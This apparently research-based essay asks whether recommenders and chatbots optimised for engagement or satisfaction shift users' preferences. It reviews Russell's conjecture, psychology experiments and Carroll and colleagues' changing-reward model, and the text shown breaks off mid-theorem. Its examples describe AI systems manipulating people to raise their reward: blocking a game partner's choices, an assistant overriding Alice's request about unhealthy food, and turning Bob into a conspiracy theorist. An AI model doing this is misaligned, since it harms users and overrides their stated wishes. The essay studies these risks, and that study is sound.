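# How optimising for satisfaction, engagement and revenue changes what people want without anyone intending it

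## The question, the terms and the central argument

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products a person sees, and in what order. Chatbots answer people in ordinary language. Companies tune both to raise measures such as ratings, minutes watched, return visits and revenue. What people see and read also affects what they like, so a system can raise these measures either by serving a person's existing tastes better or by changing them. The question is whether systems tuned in this way push people toward tastes that raise the measures, even when nobody set out to change anyone.

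In an invented but ordinary case, a woman joins a video service and watches a mix of cooking, football highlights, lectures on Roman history and the occasional chess game. The service shows her more of whatever keeps her watching longest, including fast chess with an excitable commentator. By spring, fast chess fills half her homepage. By autumn it fills nearly all of it, the lectures bore her, and she watches for twice as long as she did at the start. She would say in a survey that she liked the service. The engineers wanted people to watch more and had no opinion about whether they watched chess or lectures on Roman history.

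Two accounts fit her viewing history equally well. She may have been a chess fan all along, and the service detected it. Or the service may have made her one, and different early recommendations would have kept her interested in the Romans instead. We can't tell which is right from the log, because it contains only her choices from what the service offered.

The engineers' aim is a real one. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced a move away from recommending videos by how many clicks they attracted. YouTube explained the turn to watch time by noting that its viewers watched over 4 billion hours a month, but that the average household also watched several hours of television a day, so it had a lot of room to grow.

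### How a recommender ranks

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes how recommendation systems usually work. A fast, rough filter first cuts the available material down to a few hundred candidates. A statistical model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each one, based on how similar users responded to similar items. The system sorts the candidates by that estimate and applies some corrections, for instance to stop one poster from filling the feed. Whatever the user does next goes into the records the model learns from. By the essay's calculation, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records of over half a million videos.

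A current example comes from X (2026), the former Twitter, in the documentation for its "For You" feed. For each post the model estimates fifteen probabilities, among them that the user will like it, reply to it, linger on it, or block its author. The ranking score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The sizes of these weights strongly affect which posts rank higher. In a made-up example, a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.06. A more quarrelsome post, with a 2% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a block, scores 0.095 and ranks higher, though fewer people like it.

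According to the Knight essay, social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but the ranking algorithms mostly just pick up patterns in behavioural data. A recommender's choices also influence the behaviour it learns from, so what it learns about a user depends partly on what it learned earlier, as Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021) point out in *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, a report by experts of the Global Partnership on AI.

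### How a chatbot learns from ratings

A chatbot starts out as a language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Developers then collect judgements from raters, who pick the better of two answers to the same question, or from users, who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They use these judgements to train a second program, a reward model, to predict how much people will like an answer. Then they adjust the chatbot over many rounds of trial and error so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

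In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this as a two-phase process of learning a reward and then optimising it. They object that the usual methods represent a person's preferences with a single fixed function, even though those preferences change over time and the conversations themselves may help to change them.

### Reward, policy, horizon and proxy

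Recommenders and chatbots have some parts in common. The *reward* is the number that a learning system's training pushes up: minutes watched, say, or the reward model's mark. The *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses what to show or say, given what it has observed. The *horizon* is the number of future steps of reward that the training takes into account. With a horizon of H steps, training looks for the policy with the largest expected total

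R₀ + R₁ + … + R₍H−1₎

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. A system that counts only the present step is *myopic*.

The horizon, meaning how far ahead a system counts reward, can decide whether changing a user's tastes raises its score. Suppose one video holds a viewer for ten minutes tonight and leaves her tastes unchanged, so that she watches for ten minutes every night. Another holds her for only six minutes tonight but gives her a taste for a long series, which then holds her for fourteen minutes every night. A myopic policy, which counts only tonight's viewing, picks the first video. Over two nights, both videos lead to twenty minutes of viewing. Over three nights, the second leads to thirty-four minutes and the first to thirty, and the gap grows every night after that. A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour when that behaviour would raise its score, so here the incentive to change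 the viewer's taste appears only at a horizon of three nights or more. A feed that sorts posts by the user's predicted next response is close to myopic. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method described above for chatbots, add up reward over many steps.

Each of these rewards is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the company wants. The Knight essay explains that a company may care about advertising revenue or about happy users who come back, but has no good way to trace the effect of a single ranking decision on either. The company can measure *engagement*, meaning observed use such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits, for every item in the feed. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) reports that in experiments, users with feeds ranked by engagement kept coming back at substantially higher rates than users with chronological feeds.

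A company can instead use a *satisfaction objective*, which is a target built from measures of users' approval, such as ratings, thumbs-up or survey answers. *Revenue* is a third possible target, and satisfaction and engagement can both serve as proxies for it.

These targets diverge in practice, and so do different measures of engagement. When YouTube first brought watch time into its recommendations, views immediately fell by 20%. The company later decided that watch time was also inadequate, because people regretted some of it, and began using surveys to estimate "valued watchtime", the time viewers considered worth spending. Netflix started with satisfaction instead, by predicting star ratings, and has since moved to a more complicated approach.

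### What counts as a preference

A *preference* is a disposition to choose or value some things over others. Different ways of finding out what someone prefers can give different answers. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. The order shows a *revealed* preference, one that an observer infers from behaviour. Her two instructions to the assistant are *stated* preferences, and they conflict. Her *reflective* preference is the one she would hold after thinking it over with good information and no pressure, and it isn't obvious from the story which one that is. Her first request also expresses a *meta-preference*, a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change, because she did not want the assistant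 to act on her later appetite.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) explains that each kind of evidence about what people want has a weakness. An observer cannot use behaviour to separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it without assuming something about how rational she is. Stated preferences change with the wording of the question, and people are not always honest. Even the reflective standard, which counts what people want after calm deliberation, depends on a meta-preference, because some people may feel that their real wishes come out in moments of emotion instead.

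Most recommenders rely on revealed preferences, which predict behaviour better than ratings do. That is a problem if people engage with things they would rather not see. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* describes a study of 715 users of X. In the article, the researcher Bernstein says that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a desire for more. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* also reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm selected for them.

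*Preference shaping* is any change in a person's preferences that a system's behaviour causes, whether or not anyone intended it. The term does not imply that the change is good or bad. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, observes that reading the *Financial Times* changes a person's preferences too, and few people would want to forbid that.

### Russell's conjecture

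Russell gave the problem its best-known statement in a passage of *Human Compatible* (2019), which Murray quotes in *Algorithms That Change Us*. He considers an algorithm designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what she sees. Russell argues that it does this by changing people, rather than just by showing them things they like to click on: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." The company can then show a predictable user items she will probably click, and earn more from her. People with extreme political views, he adds, tend to be more predictable in their clicking. So the algorithm, like any rational agent, learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to gain reward.

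"Susceptible" is a better word than "predictable". Russell uses it in a later interview, the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), where he speaks of a chain of content that makes people "more susceptible" to clicking on whatever the system can send them in future. Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the company. The score rises when the system can reliably find something a user will click on. According to the Knight essay, people engage with less than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, so the score has plenty of room to rise.

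Russell's claim was a conjecture when he made it, though the passage reads like a report of fact. In the 2022 interview he said that nobody outside the companies knew what their algorithms were doing to society, because the companies kept the data. He also qualified his account with "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he states firmly that such algorithms will learn to manipulate people, but says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation.

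In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sophisticated enough system would change users to make them more predictable, as Russell described, but doubted that existing systems did. zdgroff argued that people are hard to change, so any gain from making them more predictable would be lost in the noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already want to click. One reply offered a simpler explanation of the same facts, which was that people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them, and if this makes them more extreme, that is a side effect. Another reply reported that Facebook had at least experimented with a form of reinforcement learning for its notifications. This suggested some planning ahead, and the person who found it became more worried.

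### The argument in four steps

The general argument asks for less than Russell's version does.

1. What people see changes what they want.
2. Some preferences yield a higher score than others.
3. Training, testing and selection favour whatever raises the score.
4. So preferences drift toward the high-scoring ones, unless something prevents it.

No step requires an algorithm that plans ahead. Companies develop their recommenders by trying different versions on different groups of users and comparing the results. If one version wins because it has changed its users, the company will keep it without knowing why it won. This process can therefore select for long-term effects on users even if the ranking model optimises only for their immediate responses. Nobody has to intend the result. Whether it counts as manipulation depends on how one defines the word.

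Step 1 would fail if long exposure left people wanting what they would have wanted anyway. zdgroff proposed giving a recommender to one group and not to another, then placing both in the same environment to see whether the first group had become more predictable. The same experiment could compare what the two groups choose. If they chose alike, or if the differences faded within days, that would be evidence against Step 1. But different choices may only reflect new information. A viewer who discovers that a chess channel exists may start watching it without any change in her tastes, and zdgroff did not want to count that as a changed preference. Someone in the discussion replied that the line between new information and changed preferences is thin, and asked which side a disagreement about abortion would fall on.

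Refuting step 2 would require showing that all tastes score about equally once the system has identified them. With a large enough catalogue, a service might keep someone who loves Roman history engaged for as long as someone who loves fast chess. It would then benefit from learning its users' tastes but not from changing them. A fair test would compare people whose tastes the system already predicts well, since a taste can appear to score low only because the system hasn't found it yet.

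Step 3 has to cover gains that come from changed preferences, and these may be too small or too late for the process to detect. A commenter in zdgroff's discussion asked whether training would still produce the same policy if extreme content did not make people more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because such content also gets clicks straight away. If so, changed preferences would not help explain why training produced that policy. The commenter suggested an experiment in which the algorithm can recommend either an item that many people will click on or an item that fewer will click on but that polarises those who do. If the algorithm always recommended the first, the experiment would provide no evidence that it had learned to change people. The company's own testing could still select for changed users if the tests ran long enough to register the change.

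Step 4, the conclusion, can be false even if the other steps are true, because friends, work and boredom also affect people's tastes and may outweigh a small steady push. The phrase "unless something prevents it" also needs a precise definition, or no observation could count against the argument. Feeds already contain some safeguards. X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and Facebook's formula at one time favoured posts from friends and family, apparently at some cost in short-term engagement. A fair test would require naming the safeguards in advance. If people then used a system without them for years and their preferences moved in no particular direction, or toward the low-scoring ones, the conclusion would be false. Knott and colleagues argue that testing this kind of causal claim means running different versions of the system on different groups of users. The companies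 already run such experiments, mainly to measure engagement.

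## How exposure and choice change what people want

Psychologists and economists were testing versions of Step 1, the claim that what people see changes what they want, long before recommender systems existed. Their experiments used nonsense words, household appliances, coffee mugs and, more recently, phones. The results point to several mechanisms, and it is not always clear whether people's tastes changed or something else did.

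### Familiarity

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese characters and photographs of faces, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. People gave higher ratings to the ones they had seen more often, although nobody had rewarded them or told them anything about what they saw. Zajonc called this the *mere exposure effect*. Nearly 300 published studies followed. Over the first two decades of research, the average correlation between exposure and liking was about 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

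Psychologists disagree about why repeated exposure makes people like things more. One account is that the mind processes familiar images more easily, and people mistake that ease for liking. Another is that people are wary of anything new until they have encountered it several times without harm. A third is that people reason, more or less consciously, that something they meet often is probably safe. In that case, exposure changes a belief, and the liking follows from it.

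Psychologists who pooled 268 exposure curves from 81 articles found that liking tends to rise with exposure and then fall. A service that showed its viewer nothing but fast chess might therefore make her tire of it. The experiments mostly used things people had no opinion about beforehand, so they are better evidence about how someone comes to like an unfamiliar commentator than about whether she can lose a long-standing love of Roman history.

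### Getting used to things

The falling part of the curve is *habituation*, a weakening response to something repeated. Economists study a related effect through the *reference point*, the level a person treats as normal and measures gains and losses from. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half of a group and let them trade. The owners asked for about twice as much as the others would pay, though they had owned the mugs for only a few minutes. John List later found that experienced traders of sports memorabilia showed little of this effect, so practice can apparently remove it.

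Reference points can also follow expectations, as they do in some of the models of how preferences form and change that *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys. A feed could then make things less appealing without ever showing them. A viewer who has come to expect a joke every ten seconds may find a lecture slow, even if she hasn't seen a lecture for months. This effect is hard to measure, because if she rated lectures 8 out of 10 last year and rates them 6 now, she may enjoy them less, or she may have seen better videos since and raised her standard for an 8.

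### Coming to like what one chose

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let each of them choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. They rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation was that people feel uncomfortable about turning down something good, and relieve the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so good.

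Half a century later, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's tastes changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 5 for a coffee maker, but ratings are imprecise and she gives both 5.5. She then picks the toaster, because she does like it more. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be 6 and 5. The gap has grown by a point, but her liking for each hasn't changed. Her choice only revealed a preference that the first ratings missed.

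Later experimenters answered this in two ways. Some added a control group that rates everything twice before choosing. Imprecise ratings widen the gap in that group too, so any extra widening among people who chose after the first rating but before the second must come from the choosing. Tali Sharot and colleagues had people "choose" between holiday destinations they could not see, so that the choice could not reflect an existing preference, and then told them what they had supposedly picked. People still raised their ratings of those destinations, but not when a computer had made the choice for them. So Brehm's effect is real, though his original design exaggerated it.

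According to Kanwal and Tran, choices change preferences most often when the preferences were weak or uncertain. People often choose this way on a video service, picking one thumbnail out of six and caring little about any of them. But a thousand small choices don't necessarily add up to a large change. The classic experiments measured the effect of one choice at a time, and the effects of many could cancel out or fade.

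### Preferences that form while people answer

All of these experiments rely on people reporting what they like, and the reports depend on how the experimenter asks. In the early 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In an invented example of the same form, one bet is an 80% chance of $10 and the other a 10% chance of $75. Many people choose the first bet but name a higher price for the second when asked what each is worth. A person with a fixed ranking would give the same order both ways. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment with real money, hoping to eliminate the reversal, but it persisted.

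Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them, using whatever is at hand. On a recommender, that often includes the system's prediction of how much the user will like an item.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, tested whether seeing a recommender's predicted rating changes the rating a viewer gives. They showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some read that a recommender expected them to rate it 1.5 out of 5, and others that it expected 4.5. The experimenters had invented both numbers. Viewers who saw the low number before watching gave the episode 2.78 on average, compared with 3.48 for those who saw the high number and 3.22 for those who saw no prediction. The gap of 0.7 points between the low and high groups is about 0.7 standard deviations,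 a medium-to-large effect by the usual conventions.

In a second experiment, with 197 people, the team built a real recommender and shifted its predictions up or down by 1.5 points, which produced a gap of about half a point in people's ratings. In a third, 61 people rated jokes shown with predictions that were wrong by varying amounts, and their ratings moved by 0.35 points for every point of error. The journal article that followed, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), describes the displayed rating as an anchor for a preference that the viewer constructs.

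It is less clear that anyone's taste changed. Some viewers in the sitcom experiment saw the prediction only after the episode had finished, and their ratings shifted about as much. The prediction cannot have affected their experience of the episode, so it must have affected how they turned that experience into a rating. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* treats the shifted ratings as distorted reports that contaminate the data the recommender learns from. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) notes that recommendations influence economic behaviour as well as ratings. Careless use of a rating scale is a less plausible explanation for that effect, but a changed purchase is still not a lasting change in taste. A better test would have been to check a month later which viewers wanted to watch another episode.

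When a recommender's predictions influence users' ratings, it can appear more accurate than it is, even if users' underlying tastes don't change. Developers often judge a recommender by how close its predictions come to users' later ratings. If those ratings move 0.35 points toward the prediction for each point of error, a prediction that is one point too high will look only 0.65 points too high.

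### Habit and self-control

There is better evidence about minutes of use, which a service optimising for watch time tries to increase, than about ratings. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured two things that people often confuse. *Habit formation* means that using something now raises the demand for it later. A *self-control problem* means that a person uses more of something than they would have chosen for themselves in advance. The paper defines addiction as the combination of the two.

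The experimenters recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in the spring of 2020 and installed an app that recorded screen time on their Android phones. The analysis covers 1,933 people, who at the start spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The experimenters offered a random quarter of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from this use during one three-week period. Separately, they gave a random 60% a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps.

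While the payments lasted, the paid group used the apps for 56 minutes (39%) less a day than the others. The gap was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that. If past use had no effect on present demand, the gap should have disappeared when the payments stopped.

The researchers describe this with a stock of past use, S, which changes from one three-week period to the next:

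Sₜ₊₁ = ρ(Sₜ + xₜ)

Here xₜ is use in period t, and ρ is the share of the stock that carries over. Each unit of stock raises current use by λ. They estimate ρ at about 0.30 and λ at about 1.15, so an extra minute a day in one period leads to 1.15 × 0.30, or about 0.34, extra minutes a day in the next. For the cut of 56 minutes, this gives the 19 minutes they observed. They calculated ρ and λ from these same figures, so the match doesn't test the model, but it does indicate the size of the habit. About a third of the change persisted into the next three weeks, and about a fifth into the three after that.

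The limits people set are evidence about their self-control. Nobody paid participants to use the tool, but 89% of those who had it set limits that would have cut their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits at the end. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although people spent about half of that time on other apps instead. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

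Putting the two together, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use these apps for 48 minutes a day less, or 31%, if they had no self-control problems. Habit accounts for about half of that reduction, because each day's extra use increases demand on later days. The estimate depends on a model that fits one result badly. Under the model, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

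Participants also varied widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a later summary, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They caution that the participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and that short-form video has grown dramatically since 2020.

For Step 1, the experiment shows that present use affects later demand for the same apps. It doesn't show that any particular feed changed what people wanted to see there, because the experimenters varied a payment, not the feeds. Field experiments that alter the feed itself test that more directly. The payments may also have had a lasting effect without changing people's tastes. People who spend less time on Facebook may lose touch with friends there, or forget which accounts they enjoyed, and then have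 less reason to return.

### The case that tastes don't change

In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, because a change in tastes can be used to explain any behaviour and so explains nothing. They attributed changes in behaviour to changes in prices, incomes, information and accumulated experience. On their view, someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at listening, so she enjoys each hour more and listens more, even though her underlying desire for that enjoyment hasn't changed.

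The chess viewer would be a similar case. She has learned the openings, knows the players, and gets the commentator's jokes. She always liked suspense and cleverness, and the service has trained her to find them in chess.

This is partly a disagreement about words. If a preference is a disposition to choose some things over others, she has a new one, whatever caused it. The wider argument about recommenders is also compatible with most of what Stigler and Becker say, since a system that decides what experience people accumulate will affect what they later choose. But the two views differ on whether she has lost anything. For Stigler and Becker, she could enjoy Roman history as much as she used to by brushing up on it. If her tastes have changed, she might know as much about the Romans as ever and no longer care.

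Some of the evidence does help distinguish them. Becker and Kevin Murphy later developed the theory into one of "rational" addiction, in which people foresee their habits and plan for them. Allcott and colleagues could test this because they told participants about the payments three weeks in advance. A person who plans ahead should start cutting down early, to make the paid weeks easier. Their model predicts an early cut of about 16 minutes a day if people have full foresight, but they observed a cut of about 2 minutes in the second half of the waiting period. Yet participants predicted the payments' lasting effect quite accurately, so they knew about the habit and mostly didn't act on it. The demand for limits is also hard to explain with the rational version, because someone who foresees her choices and endorses them has no reason to pay for a lock on her own phone. Stigler and Becker's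 defenders could still drop the assumptions of foresight and self-control and keep the assumption of stable tastes.

The anchoring experiments only partly support the idea that people treat a recommender's prediction as information. When Adomavicius and colleagues described their recommender as an early test version, the gap in ratings between the high and low groups shrank from 0.7 points to 0.25, which was too small to distinguish from chance. We would expect this if people discount information from a poor source. But the ratings of people who saw the prediction after watching the episode shifted too, and it is odd to need information about whether you enjoyed something you have just watched.

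An economist who sees people choose consistently might wrongly infer that their tastes are stable. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that an arbitrary number could raise or lower what people would pay for something, while people's later answers remained sensible relative to that starting point. They called this "coherent arbitrariness".

A more decisive experiment would add a step to zdgroff's proposed comparison of people with and without a recommender. Before the two groups made their choices, the experimenters would teach both the same things about chess and Roman history and test what they had learned. If the groups then chose alike, the recommender had changed only its users' knowledge and skill. If equally knowledgeable people still chose differently, that would be evidence of changed tastes. The experimenters would have to measure skill separately from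 choice. Otherwise, a defender of stable tastes could explain any difference by some unmeasured skill, and the theory would be impossible to refute. Stigler and Becker made the same complaint about theories of changing tastes.

### Which preferences move

Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments that are part of a person's sense of identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. Nearly all the experiments above changed something in the first layer, such as how people rated a joke, what price they put on a mug or how many minutes they spent on an app.

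The layers can conflict within one person, as when someone wants to limit their use the next day but wants to continue once they reach the limit. Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment set limits that would have cut their use by an average of 53 minutes a day, had they kept to them. Their use fell by 22 minutes, mainly because they pressed "snooze" when they reached a limit.

People's goals seem to change less easily than the means they use to reach them. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people keep a goal and switch freely between ways of pursuing it, so a feed might change how someone relaxes in the evening without changing how much she wants to relax. Values appear to change even more slowly. People in very different cultures organise them around the same few dimensions, and much of the change happens between generations, as younger people who grew up in different economic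 conditions replace older ones. Age also matters, since adolescents care more than adults about novelty and their peers' approval.

Some of this apparent resistance may be due to the length of the experiments, since a three-month study can't detect a change that takes ten years. Changes in the easily moved layers could also plausibly spread to the others. People tend to persist with things they have already put time into, and Franklin and colleagues point to research in which the behaviour comes first and the preference follows. The woman who clicked on fast chess because it was at the top of her homepage may, after a year of playing, join a chess club and describe herself as a chess player.

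## Satisfaction as a target and the pull toward easily satisfied preferences

A satisfaction score depends on how well what people get matches what they want. Changing people's tastes can raise the score only if some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. This condition is Step 2 of the argument, applied to satisfaction.

### What makes a preference easy to satisfy

The simplest reason some preferences are easier to satisfy is supply. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that a service may have more content for some preferences than for others. Suppose people upload thousands of fast chess games every day but only a couple of good lectures on Roman history a month. The service can keep a chess fan supplied indefinitely, but a history fan will soon run out of lectures. If the company pays for its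 content, the same budget will also more often satisfy someone who likes cheap material.

In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues illustrate the effect of supply with *Overcooked*, a video game in which players make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate. In their version, the human player gets a small bonus for doing a job she likes, and she comes to like whichever job she does. She collects three bonuses per soup if she loves only carrying onions, but just one if she loves only fetching plates. If she starts out caring only about plates, a robot partner trained to maximise her reward can do better by blocking the plates until she gives up and carries onions instead. Each onion she carries moves her taste half the remaining way toward onions, so after three she is seven-eighths of the way there.

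People are also easier to satisfy when their choices are predictable, as in Russell's conjecture, because the service fills less of the homepage with wrong guesses. Strong feelings can raise the score too, because an enthusiast may give five stars to a video that someone with milder tastes would give three.

A system that maximises satisfaction gains most when people have low standards. In another example from the 2024 paper, a system can leave a person alone or shift her into a more generous frame of mind. In her usual state, she scores being left alone at 5 and being shifted at 0. In the generous state, she scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone by 5 points in both states. But over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50 points, while shifting her at every step earns 180, because even her lower score in the generous state is higher than her best score in the usual one.

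A company could remove this particular gain by comparing each of a user's ratings with her recent average. But it would then miss some real improvements, because a user who became happier with everything would soon look no happier than before.

*Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a forum post about controlling AI, describes two kinds of people that a system told to satisfy human preferences might produce. One is an "engineered fanatic", who holds whichever values are easiest for the system to score highly on. The other is a "yes-man", who agrees to anything the system suggests. The post considers testing for manipulation by changing the system's objective slightly and seeing whether people end up with different values. For example, if engineers counted satisfaction with history videos for 10% more and viewers then became history fans instead of chess fans, the system would have been choosing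 their tastes. The test fails for yes-men because many different objectives would favour producing them. A viewer who gives every video five stars raises the system's satisfaction score however the videos are weighted.

### When changing someone pays

Here is an invented example with numbers. A viewer has a demanding taste, which a service manages to satisfy in half of her sessions. If she had an easier taste, it could satisfy her in 90% of them. Changing her taste takes five sessions of recommending things she doesn't yet like, and only 30% of those sessions satisfy her. Over 30 sessions, the two policies produce these expected numbers of satisfying sessions:

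Serve her existing taste: 30 × 0.5 = 15

Change her taste: (5 × 0.3) + (25 × 0.9) = 24

The change at first loses one satisfying session, because five sessions at 0.3 produce 1.5 satisfying sessions where the old taste would have produced 2.5. Every later session gains 0.4, so the gains outweigh the loss by the eighth session. A system with a horizon of seven sessions or fewer therefore has no incentive to make the change.

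In this example, trying to change the viewer's taste can be worthwhile even if it usually fails. Suppose a failed attempt leaves her with her old taste after five poor sessions. Over 30 sessions, the attempt still produces more satisfying sessions on average if it works on more than one viewer in ten. But the example uses numbers that favour changing her taste. If the service could satisfy the easy taste in only 55% of sessions, changing her would produce 15.25 satisfying sessions instead of 15, and that gain would vanish if one viewer in fifty gave up on the service after the five poor sessions. Improving the catalogue could also remove the incentive. If the service learned to satisfy the demanding taste in 80% of sessions, serving it would produce 24 satisfying sessions, the same as changing her.

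These figures are relevant to zdgroff's doubt, described earlier, that existing systems gain much by changing people. The potential gain depends on how much better the service can satisfy the easy taste than the demanding one. The example assumes a gap of 40 percentage points, but a real one might be much smaller.

A better survey would not solve the problem, because after the change the viewer really is satisfied in nine sessions out of ten and can sincerely say so. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant were trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, it would ignore her original request and support her unhealthy eating. Alice would end up truly satisfied, although she might have found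 this outcome horrifying at the start.

### A model in which preferences change

Engineers often describe the problem facing a learning system as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another after each action, and a reward function that scores each move. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues propose the *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, in which the scores depend on a person whose mind can change. Formally, it has five parts:

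⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of situations and A is the set of actions.
- Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in. A single state of mind is θ.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads from situation s and state of mind θ to situation s′ and state of mind θ′. The system's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to action a when it turns situation s into s′.

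A person's state of mind includes everything that affects her scores, including her beliefs, moods and preferences. Someone who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another one has changed her state of mind in this sense, though we wouldn't say her taste in food has changed. Carroll and colleagues agree that such cases generally shouldn't count as changes in what a person values, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate preferences from the rest using feedback alone. The model therefore leaves open the dispute with Stigler and Becker about whether a new chess fan has new tastes or only new skills. Either way, the system has changed how she scores a chess video.

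If a person's scores can change, a designer has to choose which ones the system should maximise. Under the *real-time reward* objective, the person scores each step according to her state of mind at that step:

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

where H is the horizon and θₜ is her state of mind at step t. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning on clicks or ratings ends up with roughly this objective whether or not anyone chose it, because each click or rating comes from the user as she is at the time. The objective is also attractive in its own right. It seems right to let people judge their experiences as they have them.

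The trouble appears in the paper's main example. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his usual self. In his usual state, Bob scores conspiracy content at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores conspiracy content at 100 and being left alone at −100. Starting from his usual state, the totals are:

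| Horizon (steps) | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With a horizon of three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. This makes him easier to satisfy in the sense used above, because the system can earn at most 10 points a step from him before the change but 100 after it.

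One objection is that Bob's first score is too mild. If a video will turn him into someone he would despise for the next ten years, he should score it far below −100, and lower still over a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and the two Bobs would keep exaggerating forever. They also point out that the real-time objective assumes 100 points from one Bob are worth as much as 100 from the other, and that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons are possible.

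The bidding war is a slightly odd reply, because real users don't set their scores strategically. But the objection requires information that clicks and ratings don't provide. Bob's rating of a video mostly reflects how much he liked it, and probably doesn't include how he feels about the person he will be after watching a hundred more like it.

We can't conclude from the arithmetic alone that the change is bad. The paper applies the same mathematics to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges while she is tired, but once she has some energy she wants them, and wants the trainer to nudge her the next time she is tired. Many people would approve of the trainer and disapprove of Bob's recommender, but a system given only the scores could not distinguish the two cases.

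The same objective can also discourage changes that a person wants. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would dislike living as a poet and would score each step at −10, so the policy with the highest real-time reward is to leave him as he is. A video service with this objective would gain nothing by helping a viewer acquire a difficult taste that made her harder to please, even if she had always wanted it.

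### When changing people must pay

Bob's numbers are made up, but Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result. Since people also change on their own, they define influence by comparing the system with a policy that never does anything. They call the way a person's scores would change under that policy the *natural reward evolution*. A policy influences the person if it makes her scores evolve differently from this baseline. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences her.

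Their Theorem 1 applies to a simplified world that meets these conditions:

- There are finitely many situations and actions, and nothing happens by chance.
- The person has two possible states of mind. She starts in θ_A, and the other is θ_B.
- She enters θ_B only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a particular situation, which the system is able to reach.
- Once she is in θ_B, she can never go back.

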